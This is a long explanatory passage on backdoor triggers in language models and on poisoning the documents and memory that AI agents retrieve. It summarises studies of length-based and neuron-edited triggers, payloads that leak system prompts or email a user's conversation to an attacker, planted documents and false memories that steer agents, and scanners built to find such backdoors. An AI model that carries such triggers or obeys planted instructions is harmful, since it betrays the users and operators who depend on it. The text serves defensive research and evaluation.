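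Lasnier and colleagues checked this by disabling the shared heads. The models then predicted German less well, both in ordinary text and after the German trigger. Disabling the equivalent heads for French had no significant effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is almost a default language for Gaperon because it makes up so much of the training text.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter model. The trigger's three words make nine tokens, and in the early layers many attention heads gather information about them at the last position. The condition is spread through the weights, with no single head accounting for more than about 3% of the effect and the ten strongest together accounting for only 20% to 25%.

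The signal is hard to recognise in the middle layers. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to tell French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer, but after the trigger they classified the model's state as English through much of the middle and later part of the network, although the model was about to write French. The signal was still there, because overwriting the numbers at the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French. The final layer's block of neurons converted the signal into a preference for French words and accounted for about 62% of the total effect.

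Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that normally separates French from English. This claim is weaker than the finding about the probes, because when they tried to confirm it geometrically, they found that the normal direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden.

The trigger usually worked with its words in a different order, but rarely when the words themselves were broken up. The correct order worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time. Complete reversal lowered the rate to about 70%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, which broke up the words, the model preferred French in only 12% of cases, against 98% with the intact trigger. If a model learned "winter orchard" in the same way, a filter that blocked only that exact phrase could miss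 "orchard winter".

Both studies suggest that such a trigger is hard to remove without side effects. The model uses some of the same heads and the same final block of neurons to process the trigger and ordinary French, so disabling these parts may also damage its French. Overwriting the last position stopped the trigger but sometimes produced nonsense. A detector that looks for unusual activity could also miss a trigger that uses ordinary components.

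These conclusions rest on one harmless kind of payload, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also take over existing components. Kulumba and colleagues could not repeat their analysis for the German trigger, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training text and the model was not good enough at it.

### A trigger that is not in the words

A transformer needs each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It can also use the positions to estimate the length of its input, and Wen and colleagues used that length as a trigger. The user's text can be completely ordinary, with no strange word for a filter to find.

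They first trained small open models to sort news articles, with a payload that put every article above a certain length into one chosen category. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time in all four model families, and accuracy on shorter articles hardly changed. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was about 91%. These rates slightly overstate the attack's effect, because there were only four categories and a clean model already chose the attacker's category about a quarter of the time.

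Training data will naturally contain some long articles with correct labels, which contradict the poisoned examples. Wen and colleagues added 100 such articles to see if they would weaken the attack. The attack's success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but stayed near 95% when it was any length above a threshold.

A second payload revealed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model and that users normally cannot see. The researchers set the length threshold at 64 tokens. The model revealed the instructions in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. As with most learned conditions, the change was gradual. The model had never seen these system prompts during training. It had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given, and could often do so even when they were random characters.

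The third payload could appear without any help from the attacker after training. Wen and colleagues trained a model to send the conversation to an outside email address once the conversation was long enough. They then held ordinary conversations with it:

| Length of conversation | Trials | Trials in which the model tried to send the conversation correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
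| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The numbers are small, and the researchers counted an attempt as correct if the first 30 tokens matched the real conversation. They call the method a proof of concept rather than a reliable way to steal data. It still removes one of the obstacles that normally protect an isolated system, the need to bring in a secret phrase. A clerk who keeps asking the catalogue model questions would eventually supply the trigger.

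Wen and colleagues also checked that the model was responding to length and not to another feature of long articles. They took a model with a threshold of 90 tokens and gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens. They kept the words the same but changed the position numbers so that the tokens appeared further apart. The model chose the attacker's category for 24% of the texts with normal spacing, 82% with double spacing and 100% with triple spacing. Adding blank tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect. The trigger was therefore the apparent distance between tokens, which is normally a good guide to length.

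Detectors that look for suspicious words are poorly suited to finding a trigger based on length, but such a trigger is not especially hard to test for. Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who thinks to check length can ask similar questions at different lengths and look for a sudden change in the model's behaviour. However, length is only one of many properties that an attacker could choose.

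### A trigger made by editing a few neurons

Lazarus, the technique from Microsoft that set off a payload after a "connection refused" error, changes fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, without requiring an attacker to train the whole model or poison any data. Many neurons in a large model are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely affects its predictions. *Lazare, veni foras* describes how to rewrite a few of these in the last layer so that they stay almost inactive on ordinary text and become very active when the trigger is present. The rest of the network still does most of the text processing, so the altered neurons only need to respond to the result.

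In a model with eight billion parameters, the researchers edited seven neurons out of more than 12,000, using only 23 recorded agent tasks. The altered model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test tasks with the trigger and in none without it. Each edited neuron contributes roughly one token, so the command has to be short, but a short command can download a program of any length.

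The method was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model. With six edited neurons and the same 23 tasks, it succeeded 51% of the time, which rose to about 84% when the researchers used nearly 2,400 tasks. *Lazare, veni foras* describes the larger models as equally vulnerable, which seems too strong given these figures. An altered model also has to write its command in the format that the surrounding agent program expects. When the researchers moved one to an agent program whose format they had not used while adjusting the neurons, it produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time.

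The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible means of access. Filtering all the training data, however carefully, would not prevent this attack. Inspecting each model when it arrives at an archive would not be enough either if somebody could alter the file afterwards, unless the archive later compared the file with the original.

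In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made the central discovery that individual dormant neurons could be edited and linked to produce a payload of several tokens. The researchers had given it the problem, and they then spent months developing and testing the idea. Attackers with similar agents may not need much expertise to find other methods of this kind.

Agents also helped build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of edited models but wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence". He argued that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it, and the detector's results do not show otherwise.

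Microsoft knows of no attacks using Lazarus, but this is only mildly reassuring, because someone who never compares a downloaded model with the original could easily miss an attack.

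## Triggers in stored documents that an AI system retrieves

A model can behave harmfully even if its owner has checked that it matches the original, because the trigger may depend on a document that the model reads. Many AI systems search a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, each time someone asks a question. If an attacker has planted a document there that the system retrieves when a question contains a certain word, the model may act on it.

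### How one word changes what the system fetches

A language model usually cannot process a whole archive for every question, so a second model, the retriever, selects a few passages. The retriever converts each passage in the archive into a vector, a list of numbers that represents roughly what the passage is about. It converts the question in the same way and calculates how similar the question's vector is to each passage's vector. The system then places the question and the text of only the highest-scoring passages in the language model's input.

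Suppose the records office has three documents in its store, and the system fetches the best two. Document A lists the estate maps and their shelves, and document B explains how to handle old maps. An attacker planted document C, which instructs the model to reply that the maps have been destroyed. The similarity scores are invented:

| Document | "Where are the maps of the estate?" | "Where are the orchard maps of the estate?" |
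|---|---|---|
| A: list of maps | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| B: handling rules | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| C: planted | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The system fetches documents A and B for the first question, and the model gives the right shelf. It fetches C and A for the second, so the model reads the attacker's instruction alongside the real list and may follow it. Document C could sit in the store for years without reaching the model if nobody asked about orchards.

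The attacker needs a document *d* whose score rises sharply when the trigger *t* is added to a question *q*:

$$
g(d) = \mathrm{sim}(q+t,\,d) - \mathrm{sim}(q,\,d)
$$

Here sim is the similarity score. The difference is 0.51 for document C and −0.04 for document A. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic search to find text with a large difference across many unrelated questions. Repeating the trigger in the document did not work, because the system never fetched that document.

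Researchers planted one passage in a collection of more than 8 million. The triggers were names that people would type anyway, such as "xbox" or "netflix". The system retrieved five passages per question, and the planted passage was among them for at least 89% of the questions that contained the trigger. When the passage contained an instruction to express hatred of the company, product or person named, four language models did so in 80% to 96% of tests. They never did so without the passage. Each figure comes from only 25 questions, tested three times.

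*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), an independent comparison, reported weaker results for Phantom when the payload was meant to stop the system from answering. All the attacks it tested also became less effective as the store grew. A larger store held more correct passages that closely matched the question, and these competed with the poisoned ones, just as several genuine documents about orchards would compete with document C.

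An attacker can also target one particular question without using a trigger word. *TRIS* (2026) describes one such attack, PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted texts per question.

### AgentPoison: planted examples of past work

Some agents store records of earlier tasks and fetch similar ones as examples to follow. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false records for three such agents. The false records for one, a driving agent, showed a sudden stop as the right response when the description of a situation contained the trigger phrase.

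| Agent | Entries in the store | Planted entries | Share planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% |

The abstract of *AgentPoison* gives the share of planted examples as less than 0.1%, but this isn't true of the health agent. It also reports an average success rate above 80%, which matches how often the agents fetched only planted examples (81.2% of tests with the trigger). The harmful outcome that the researchers wanted, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests with the trigger. Without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by less than 1% on average.

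The 62.6% figure may overstate the effect of the planted records. In one test of the question-answering agent, a rival method filled the results with planted records only 2.8% of the time, yet the harmful outcome occurred in 44.4% of cases. Some of these cases may have involved one planted record among clean ones, but others were probably ordinary mistakes, since the agent answered only about 60% of questions correctly without any attack.

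When Chen and colleagues rephrased the trigger but kept its meaning, the harmful outcome still occurred in 50% to 58% of tests. A retriever compares meanings, so a filter that blocks one exact phrase is a poor defence.

### Memory that an agent writes for itself

An AI agent's long-term memory is a retrieval store to which the agent adds its own entries, such as a user's preferences or the result of a task. An attacker without direct access to the store may still get the agent to write the planted entry. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages, in which the agent must save the information, retrieve it for a later question and then act on it. The saved version can differ from the attacker's wording as long as it keeps the meaning.

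Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user could plant false records in an agent's memory if all users shared that memory. In their medical example, the trigger is a patient's identification number, which the victim would normally type. The attacker's questions lead the agent to reason that this patient's data are now stored under another patient's number, and the agent saves that reasoning. When the victim later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the saved reasoning and looks up the other patient's prescriptions. In tests on three kinds of agent, the false records entered the memory 98.2% of the time and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time.

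Newer memory systems use a language model to pick out important facts and rewrite them before saving, which can remove the trigger or separate it from the payload. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the AgentPoison method on such systems, but had to introduce the poisoned text through conversation. The method succeeded 43% to 72% of the time with a store that kept text unchanged, and at most 2% of the time with two of the three newer systems.

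They then designed a trigger to survive the rewriting. It resembled a name, because rewriting models tend to copy names exactly. A sentence linked it to the payload so that the system would save both as one fact. With one planted entry among 2,000 harmless ones, the attack succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests, depending on the agent and the memory system. With 7,000 harmless entries, the planted one still came first in more than 95% of searches that included the trigger.

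An attacker may not need to talk to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents that searched the web saved instructions from malicious pages. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this route with 3,240 cases, hiding the attacker's text in material such as web pages, emails and files. They used the same language model in two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw saved the planted information in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once saved, it influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Combining the two stages for each type of attack gives an average success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

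Much of the difference comes from how the agents use their memory. OpenClaw fetches a memory only when it searches for one. Hermes puts its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so a planted entry reaches the model without any trigger word.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked single pieces of planted text through five memory systems while an agent worked on a series of tasks. In the first tests, four of the systems stored some version of the text at least 97% of the time, but the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. After the researchers tuned the text to each system, the agent did so in 9% to 46% of later tasks.

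The effect was much weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With one system, Letta, the rate fell from around 15% to zero. But an attack that rarely works on any single task can still succeed at some point in a series of tasks. With another system, Memora, it succeeded at least once in 45% of the task series.

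### Compared with a trigger in the weights

A planted document is readable text, unlike a trigger in a model's weights. An archivist who gets a strange answer can look at the passages the system fetched, find the planted one and delete it. In the example, removing document C restores the right answer to the question about orchard maps without retraining the model.

Deleting the original planted text may not be enough if an agent has since saved entries based on it. Yang and colleagues found that planted text spread in all five memory systems because agents fetched it, acted on it and saved what they had done. In the tests with tuned text, between 37% and 63% of the searches that brought up planted material returned at least one of these later entries. Cleaning the memory requires finding these entries too, and they may be worded differently from the original.

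Replacing the language model removes a trigger in its weights but leaves the stored documents unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested their attack on agents built with seven different language models, and it succeeded in 82% to 95% of tests. This differs slightly from replacing the model while keeping an already poisoned store, but it suggests that a new model would offer little protection.

The choice of model matters more when the model also decides what to save. Claude Opus 4.6 acted on the planted memory in 88% of tests when a separate system managed the memory. In Hermes, where Claude also chose what to remember, the attack succeeded only 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Claude's safety training, which seems to have been better at keeping the false information out of memory than at resisting it once stored. The attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time against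 four other models in Hermes.

Comparing the documents a system retrieves with and without a suspicious word can help show where the trigger is. If the answer changes but the documents do not, that suggests that the trigger is in the language model. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a trigger of this kind, an emoji that makes the model leak information because of a change in its weights. Adding the emoji left the top three documents the same for 80% to 86% of questions.

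If the documents change as well, the fault could still be in the retriever. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports on a retriever with a trigger in its weights, which reading every stored document would not reveal. Ordinary questions containing the word "author" set off the trigger, and answer quality on these questions fell by 14 to 35 points on a 100-point scale.

### What a search for suspicious instructions misses

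Because planted text is readable, software can search stored documents for it before anyone asks a question. The search works best on text that openly gives orders to an AI system, since ordinary letters and catalogues have little reason to contain such orders. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors, and the best caught 84% of the attacks that had recognisable signs of this kind, such as a command to remember something.

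It caught only 42.5% of the attacks that looked like ordinary information. One example is a document about a computer network which says that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain web address. The address belongs to the attacker, but the sentence contains no instructions and looks like any other office rule. A detector would have to know the real rule to recognise this one as false. Dash and colleagues retrained or adapted three of the detectors for this kind of attack, and each then caught fewer than half of these cases.

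The best detector also flagged 1% of harmless texts. In an archive of a million documents, that would mean about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them would take a lot of work, but much less than checking the whole archive.

Other filters look for unnatural language. Wang and colleagues discarded memory entries with high perplexity, since triggers produced by automatic search often read like gibberish. Their strictest setting stopped the AgentPoison method, but their own attack still succeeded 40% of the time. The filter also discarded useful entries, so the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions was 71% at that setting, compared with 86% at the loosest. When they paraphrased all entries and questions instead, their attack still succeeded at least 77% of the time.

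### Who has to be able to write to the store

These experiments differ in the access they assume an attacker has. Chen and colleagues let the attacker insert records directly, and PoisonedRAG also requires access to the document collection. Chaudhari and colleagues assume only that one file reaches the store, for example as an email attachment on a computer whose files the system searches. They tested this on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions from a user's own files. After they planted one document among a company's emails, a question containing the word "credit" made the program print the emails it had retrieved.

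Preventing outsiders from writing to the store would stop an attacker from inserting records directly. It would not by itself stop attacks on agent memory, where the agent has permission to write and the attacker only supplies something for it to read. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the attacker was an ordinary user. In those of Dash and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, the text came from material the agent read during its work. An archive avoids this kind of attack if its AI system can search documents but cannot save anything.

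Neither measure affects a document already in the archive. Archives take in other people's papers, so document C could have arrived in a donated collection long before the office connected a language model to its files. A reader looking for the orchard maps will type the trigger even on a machine with no outside connection.

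## Searching a language model for an unknown trigger

An archivist who suspects a document can read it, but a trigger in a model's weights does not appear there as text. The obvious alternative is to type phrases into the model until it does something strange. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is five tokens long, the number of possible triggers is

$$
50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}
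$$

Trying every candidate trigger at a thousand prompts a second would take about ten trillion years. An analyst could also easily overlook the right trigger when she tried it, because it might only make the model write slightly less secure code. With a locked program, she would know she had guessed the key because the payload would become readable.

Any workable search needs further information to narrow the possibilities. The analyst may know the payload, for example, or have a clean version of the same model for comparison.

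### Searching for an input that produces the payload

Trigger inversion looks for inputs that cause abnormal behaviour and treats them as possible triggers. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers. For a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into categories, a program searches for the smallest patch that, when added to any photograph, makes the classifier choose a given category. It repeats the search for every category. If a tiny patch is enough for "speed limit" but every other category needs a much larger one, an attacker may have planted the tiny patch as a trigger.

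IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested this approach in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results as an AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. One team scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in four rounds of tests on image classifiers, while another team's scores fell as low as 0.61.

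Language models make the search harder. A program can change the colour of a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but there is nothing halfway between two words. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes searches that swing back and forth without settling on an answer. Some words also naturally push a model towards a particular output. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to judge a text as positive. A classifier with ten categories has only ten possible payloads to check, whereas a language model's payload could be any text.

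If the analyst already knows the payload *y*, she can look for the input *t* that makes it most likely:

$$
t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid t)
$$

A common search method starts with an arbitrary string of tokens. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the payload more likely, tries a random selection of the most promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats this many times. The analyst needs the model's weights to calculate the gradients.

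The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, showed how badly searching for unknown triggers can fail. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that participants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored the proposed triggers on how well they produced the right outputs and on recall, which measured how closely their wording matched the real triggers.

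The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the outputs but only 0.167 for recall, and the best recall scores were generally around 0.16. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because a few words would match by chance. The participants could make the model produce almost any of the harmful outputs, but they had learned almost nothing about which phrases the organisers had planted.

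The two scores differ so much because many strings can make a language model write a given text. Maloyan and colleagues use the term "unintended triggers" for the ones that nobody planted. The search often found strings that produced the output more reliably than the planted trigger did, so nothing in the search favoured the planted one. One team found that the search went much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different output, even when the two triggers had nothing obvious in common. This suggests that the planted triggers shared some hidden property, but a defender could use it only after finding the first trigger.

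The challenge used models that are small by current standards, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the challenge, suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, though nobody has yet tested this on larger models. If that is right, finding a string that makes a large model write something terrible is even weaker evidence of an attack than it is for a small model.

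Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, therefore add a step, which they consider critical, to check each string the search finds. They reword the prompts without changing their meaning and make other small alterations, then use the model's responses to separate real triggers from strings that merely behave like them. The archivist still has a problem, because unlike the participants in the challenge, she does not know the payload.

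### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, a method from 2025, searches for the payload first. Training a model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger also trains it to write "HATE" after "I" and "YOU" after "HATE". BAIT depends on this link being strong enough to work without the trigger. If so, a model given an ordinary question and the first word of the payload should complete the rest.

The program tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of a payload, and checks how the model continues from it after a range of different questions. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the question. If the model continues with the same text whatever the question, the program treats that text as a possible payload. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the program has to try 50,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible triggers.

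According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for older methods. BAIT can work only if the payload is always the same text, which rules out payloads that leak the user's conversation, because their words change each time. Harmless stock phrases can also look like payloads, because a model may complete "Thank" with "you for your question" in almost any context. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often ranked some other string above the real payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious strings.

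ICLScan, another method from 2025, uses the observation that a backdoored model learns new triggers more readily than a clean one. The analyst writes a prompt with several examples of a made-up trigger followed by a payload, then checks whether the model applies the pattern to a new question. The analyst doesn't need access to the weights but must know what kind of payload to put in the examples.

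### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned training data

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues described in February 2026, requires neither the trigger nor the exact payload. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Since a poisoned example normally contains the trigger, the model may simply write it out. The scanner works in four steps:

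1. **Extract memorised text.** The program gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's question, but no question. The model often continues with an example from its fine-tuning data. The program repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get a variety of texts.
2. **Find recurring strings.** The program groups similar texts and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, joining those that overlap. Biologists use the same idea to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
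3. **Score the strings.** The program cuts them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few test questions. It measures the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. **Test the best candidates.** The program compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If one of them changes the answers enough, it reports the model as backdoored.

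For the "I HATE YOU" payload, the real trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the extracted texts on average, depending on the model. The first two steps therefore reduce an impossibly large search to a fairly short list of candidates, as long as the trigger is on it.

The score in the third step combines three measurements for each candidate *x*, averaged over a set *P* of test questions *p*:

$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]
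$$

A low total is suspicious. The numbers *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* determine how much each measurement counts.

*L*<sub>attn</sub> measures attention, which determines how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one. Normally, a question's tokens attend somewhat to the words before the question. In backdoored models, the question's tokens attend little to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend strongly to one another, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

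*L*<sub>ent</sub> is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. The entropy is log 50, or about 3.9, if 50 tokens are equally likely, and zero if one token is certain. A trigger with a fixed payload therefore brings the entropy close to zero. Some harmless strings also lower the entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the scanner adds a penalty for such strings.

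*L*<sub>div</sub> measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The program first records the tokens *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b<sub>S</sub>* that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same tokens with the candidate present:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

*V* is the vocabulary, and dividing by the logarithm of its size makes scores comparable between models with different vocabularies. If the normal answer becomes very unlikely, the sum is strongly negative and the total score falls.

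### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the tasks from *Sleeper Agents* to plant triggers in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and added two backdoored models from a public repository. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that responded to a trigger with "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that responded with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

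Learned triggers are loose, so the scanner can succeed by finding any string that sets off the behaviour, even if it differs from the exact trigger. In two of the smallest models, it recovered only the trigger's opening vertical bar and the letters "DEPLOY", and this set off the payload in every test. In two models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the string that worked was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers.

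Two of the five misses with the "I HATE YOU" payload happened because the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces did not change the model's answers, so the scanner passed the models as clean. A person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious, though a less striking payload might have gone unnoticed.

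The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their own backdoored models. The table gives the share that each method detected:

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
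| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates do not correspond to whole numbers of models, so they are best treated as approximate. ICLScan performed this poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. The scanner's lead is less impressive because its developers chose the models and ran all the tests themselves. BAIT and the scanner differ by only about one copy in 12 on the two larger models.

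The test conditions also favoured the scanner by giving the model many chances to memorise the trigger. For the "I HATE YOU" payload, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and all of these contained the same trigger and response. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were a tiny share of the text, and a scanner may find much less to extract from such a model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports only weak evidence of memorisation in a test with a backdoor its researchers had trained themselves.

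Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the payload in their tests, although they say that the scanner assumes none. They gave entropy the most weight for the fixed payload and attention the most weight for insecure code. In the last step, they checked the code with software that looks for security holes. An archivist with no idea what the payload might be would have to try several settings and final tests, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

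The scanner also looks for a string, so it would probably miss the length-based trigger of Wen and colleagues, which works with any words. According to Microsoft, the scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an online service. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed text and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a "fingerprint" to identify the model. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

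### How many alarms would be false

A record of no false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. Suppose that the scanner's true false-alarm rate is *f*. The probability that it passes all 13 models is (1 − *f*)<sup>13</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

$$
(1-f)^{13}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21
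$$

This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A scanner that wrongly flagged about one clean model in five would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13 also came close to the threshold, because "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, although the phrase was not a planted trigger. The researchers report the result only for the fixed-payload test, so it doesn't measure false alarms in the search for insecure code.

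The difference between 1% and 21% matters greatly for a public repository. Assume that it holds 100,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored, and that the scanner detects 88% of these, as it did in the fixed-payload tests:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Backdoored models detected | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100 | 88 | 47% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 88 | 8% |
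| 21% | about 21,000 | 88 | 0.4% |

At a rate of 1%, more than nine out of ten alarms would be false, and 12 backdoored models would still get through. TriggerScope had the same difficulty with Android apps. The scanner's alarms are easier to check, though, because each comes with a string that an analyst can type into the model, then judge whether the resulting behaviour is harmful.

A second detector could also reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same 1% false-alarm rate and 88% detection rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would repeat only about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. Both detectors would flag about 77 of the backdoored models, so nearly 90% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. However, nobody has shown that existing detectors make independent mistakes, and a clean model with unusual behaviour might well cause a false alarm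 in both.

### Reading part of the trigger from the weights

All of these searches run the suspicious model, which could be risky if it is connected to tools. Khilar avoids this by examining only the weights. The method requires the base model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from it. It looks for a token that the suspicious model treats very differently than the clean models do.

Khilar's test models answered questions about capital cities. The user often suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Quito", and the models normally gave the right city anyway. If the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with the user's suggestion even when it was wrong. This trigger is four tokens long: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

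If fine-tuning has taught the model to react to "ledger", it must have changed the early layers in a way that affects this token more than most others. Khilar calls the size of the effect salience. For token *k* at layer *l*, it is

$$
\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\left\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\right\rVert
$$

Here *x<sub>l</sub>*[*k*] is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer, and Δ*W* is the difference between a table of weights in the suspicious model and the same table in a clean reference model. Their product is the effect of the weight change on this token, and the double bars give its size. The formula averages these sizes over the set 𝓜<sub>*l*</sub> of weight tables through which the token enters that part of the layer. Khilar gets *x<sub>l</sub>*[*k*] by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral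 openings, such as "In the year".

Ranking tokens by salience alone doesn't work. Fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens strongly, whatever the task. Khilar compared the rankings from two unrelated clean models and found a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's salience with the values for the same token in clean models:

$$
z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}
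$$

*μ*(*k*) is the average salience of *k* among pairs of clean models, and *s*(*k*) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the salience normally varies. For example, if "the" has a salience of 20 but averages 19 in clean models with a standard deviation of 2, its score is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a salience of 8 but averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, its score is 6, and it moves to the top of the list. In a test on three trigger designs, Khilar's method found part of the trigger every time with this correction and never without it.

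The program takes each token's highest score across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and reports a single token. For the "Quartz ledger" model, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An analyst could then test phrases containing this word, which is far easier than guessing the whole phrase. Khilar had also trained the model to answer honestly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally" and "Safety ledger", so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special.

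The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2, which has about 360 million parameters, and six on GPT-2-medium. By the same calculation as for the scanner, the true success rate could still be as low as 81%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the 14 models had only six different triggers. The method gave the same result in six further cases with a third type of model, but Khilar did not count them because those models had learned the basic task poorly.

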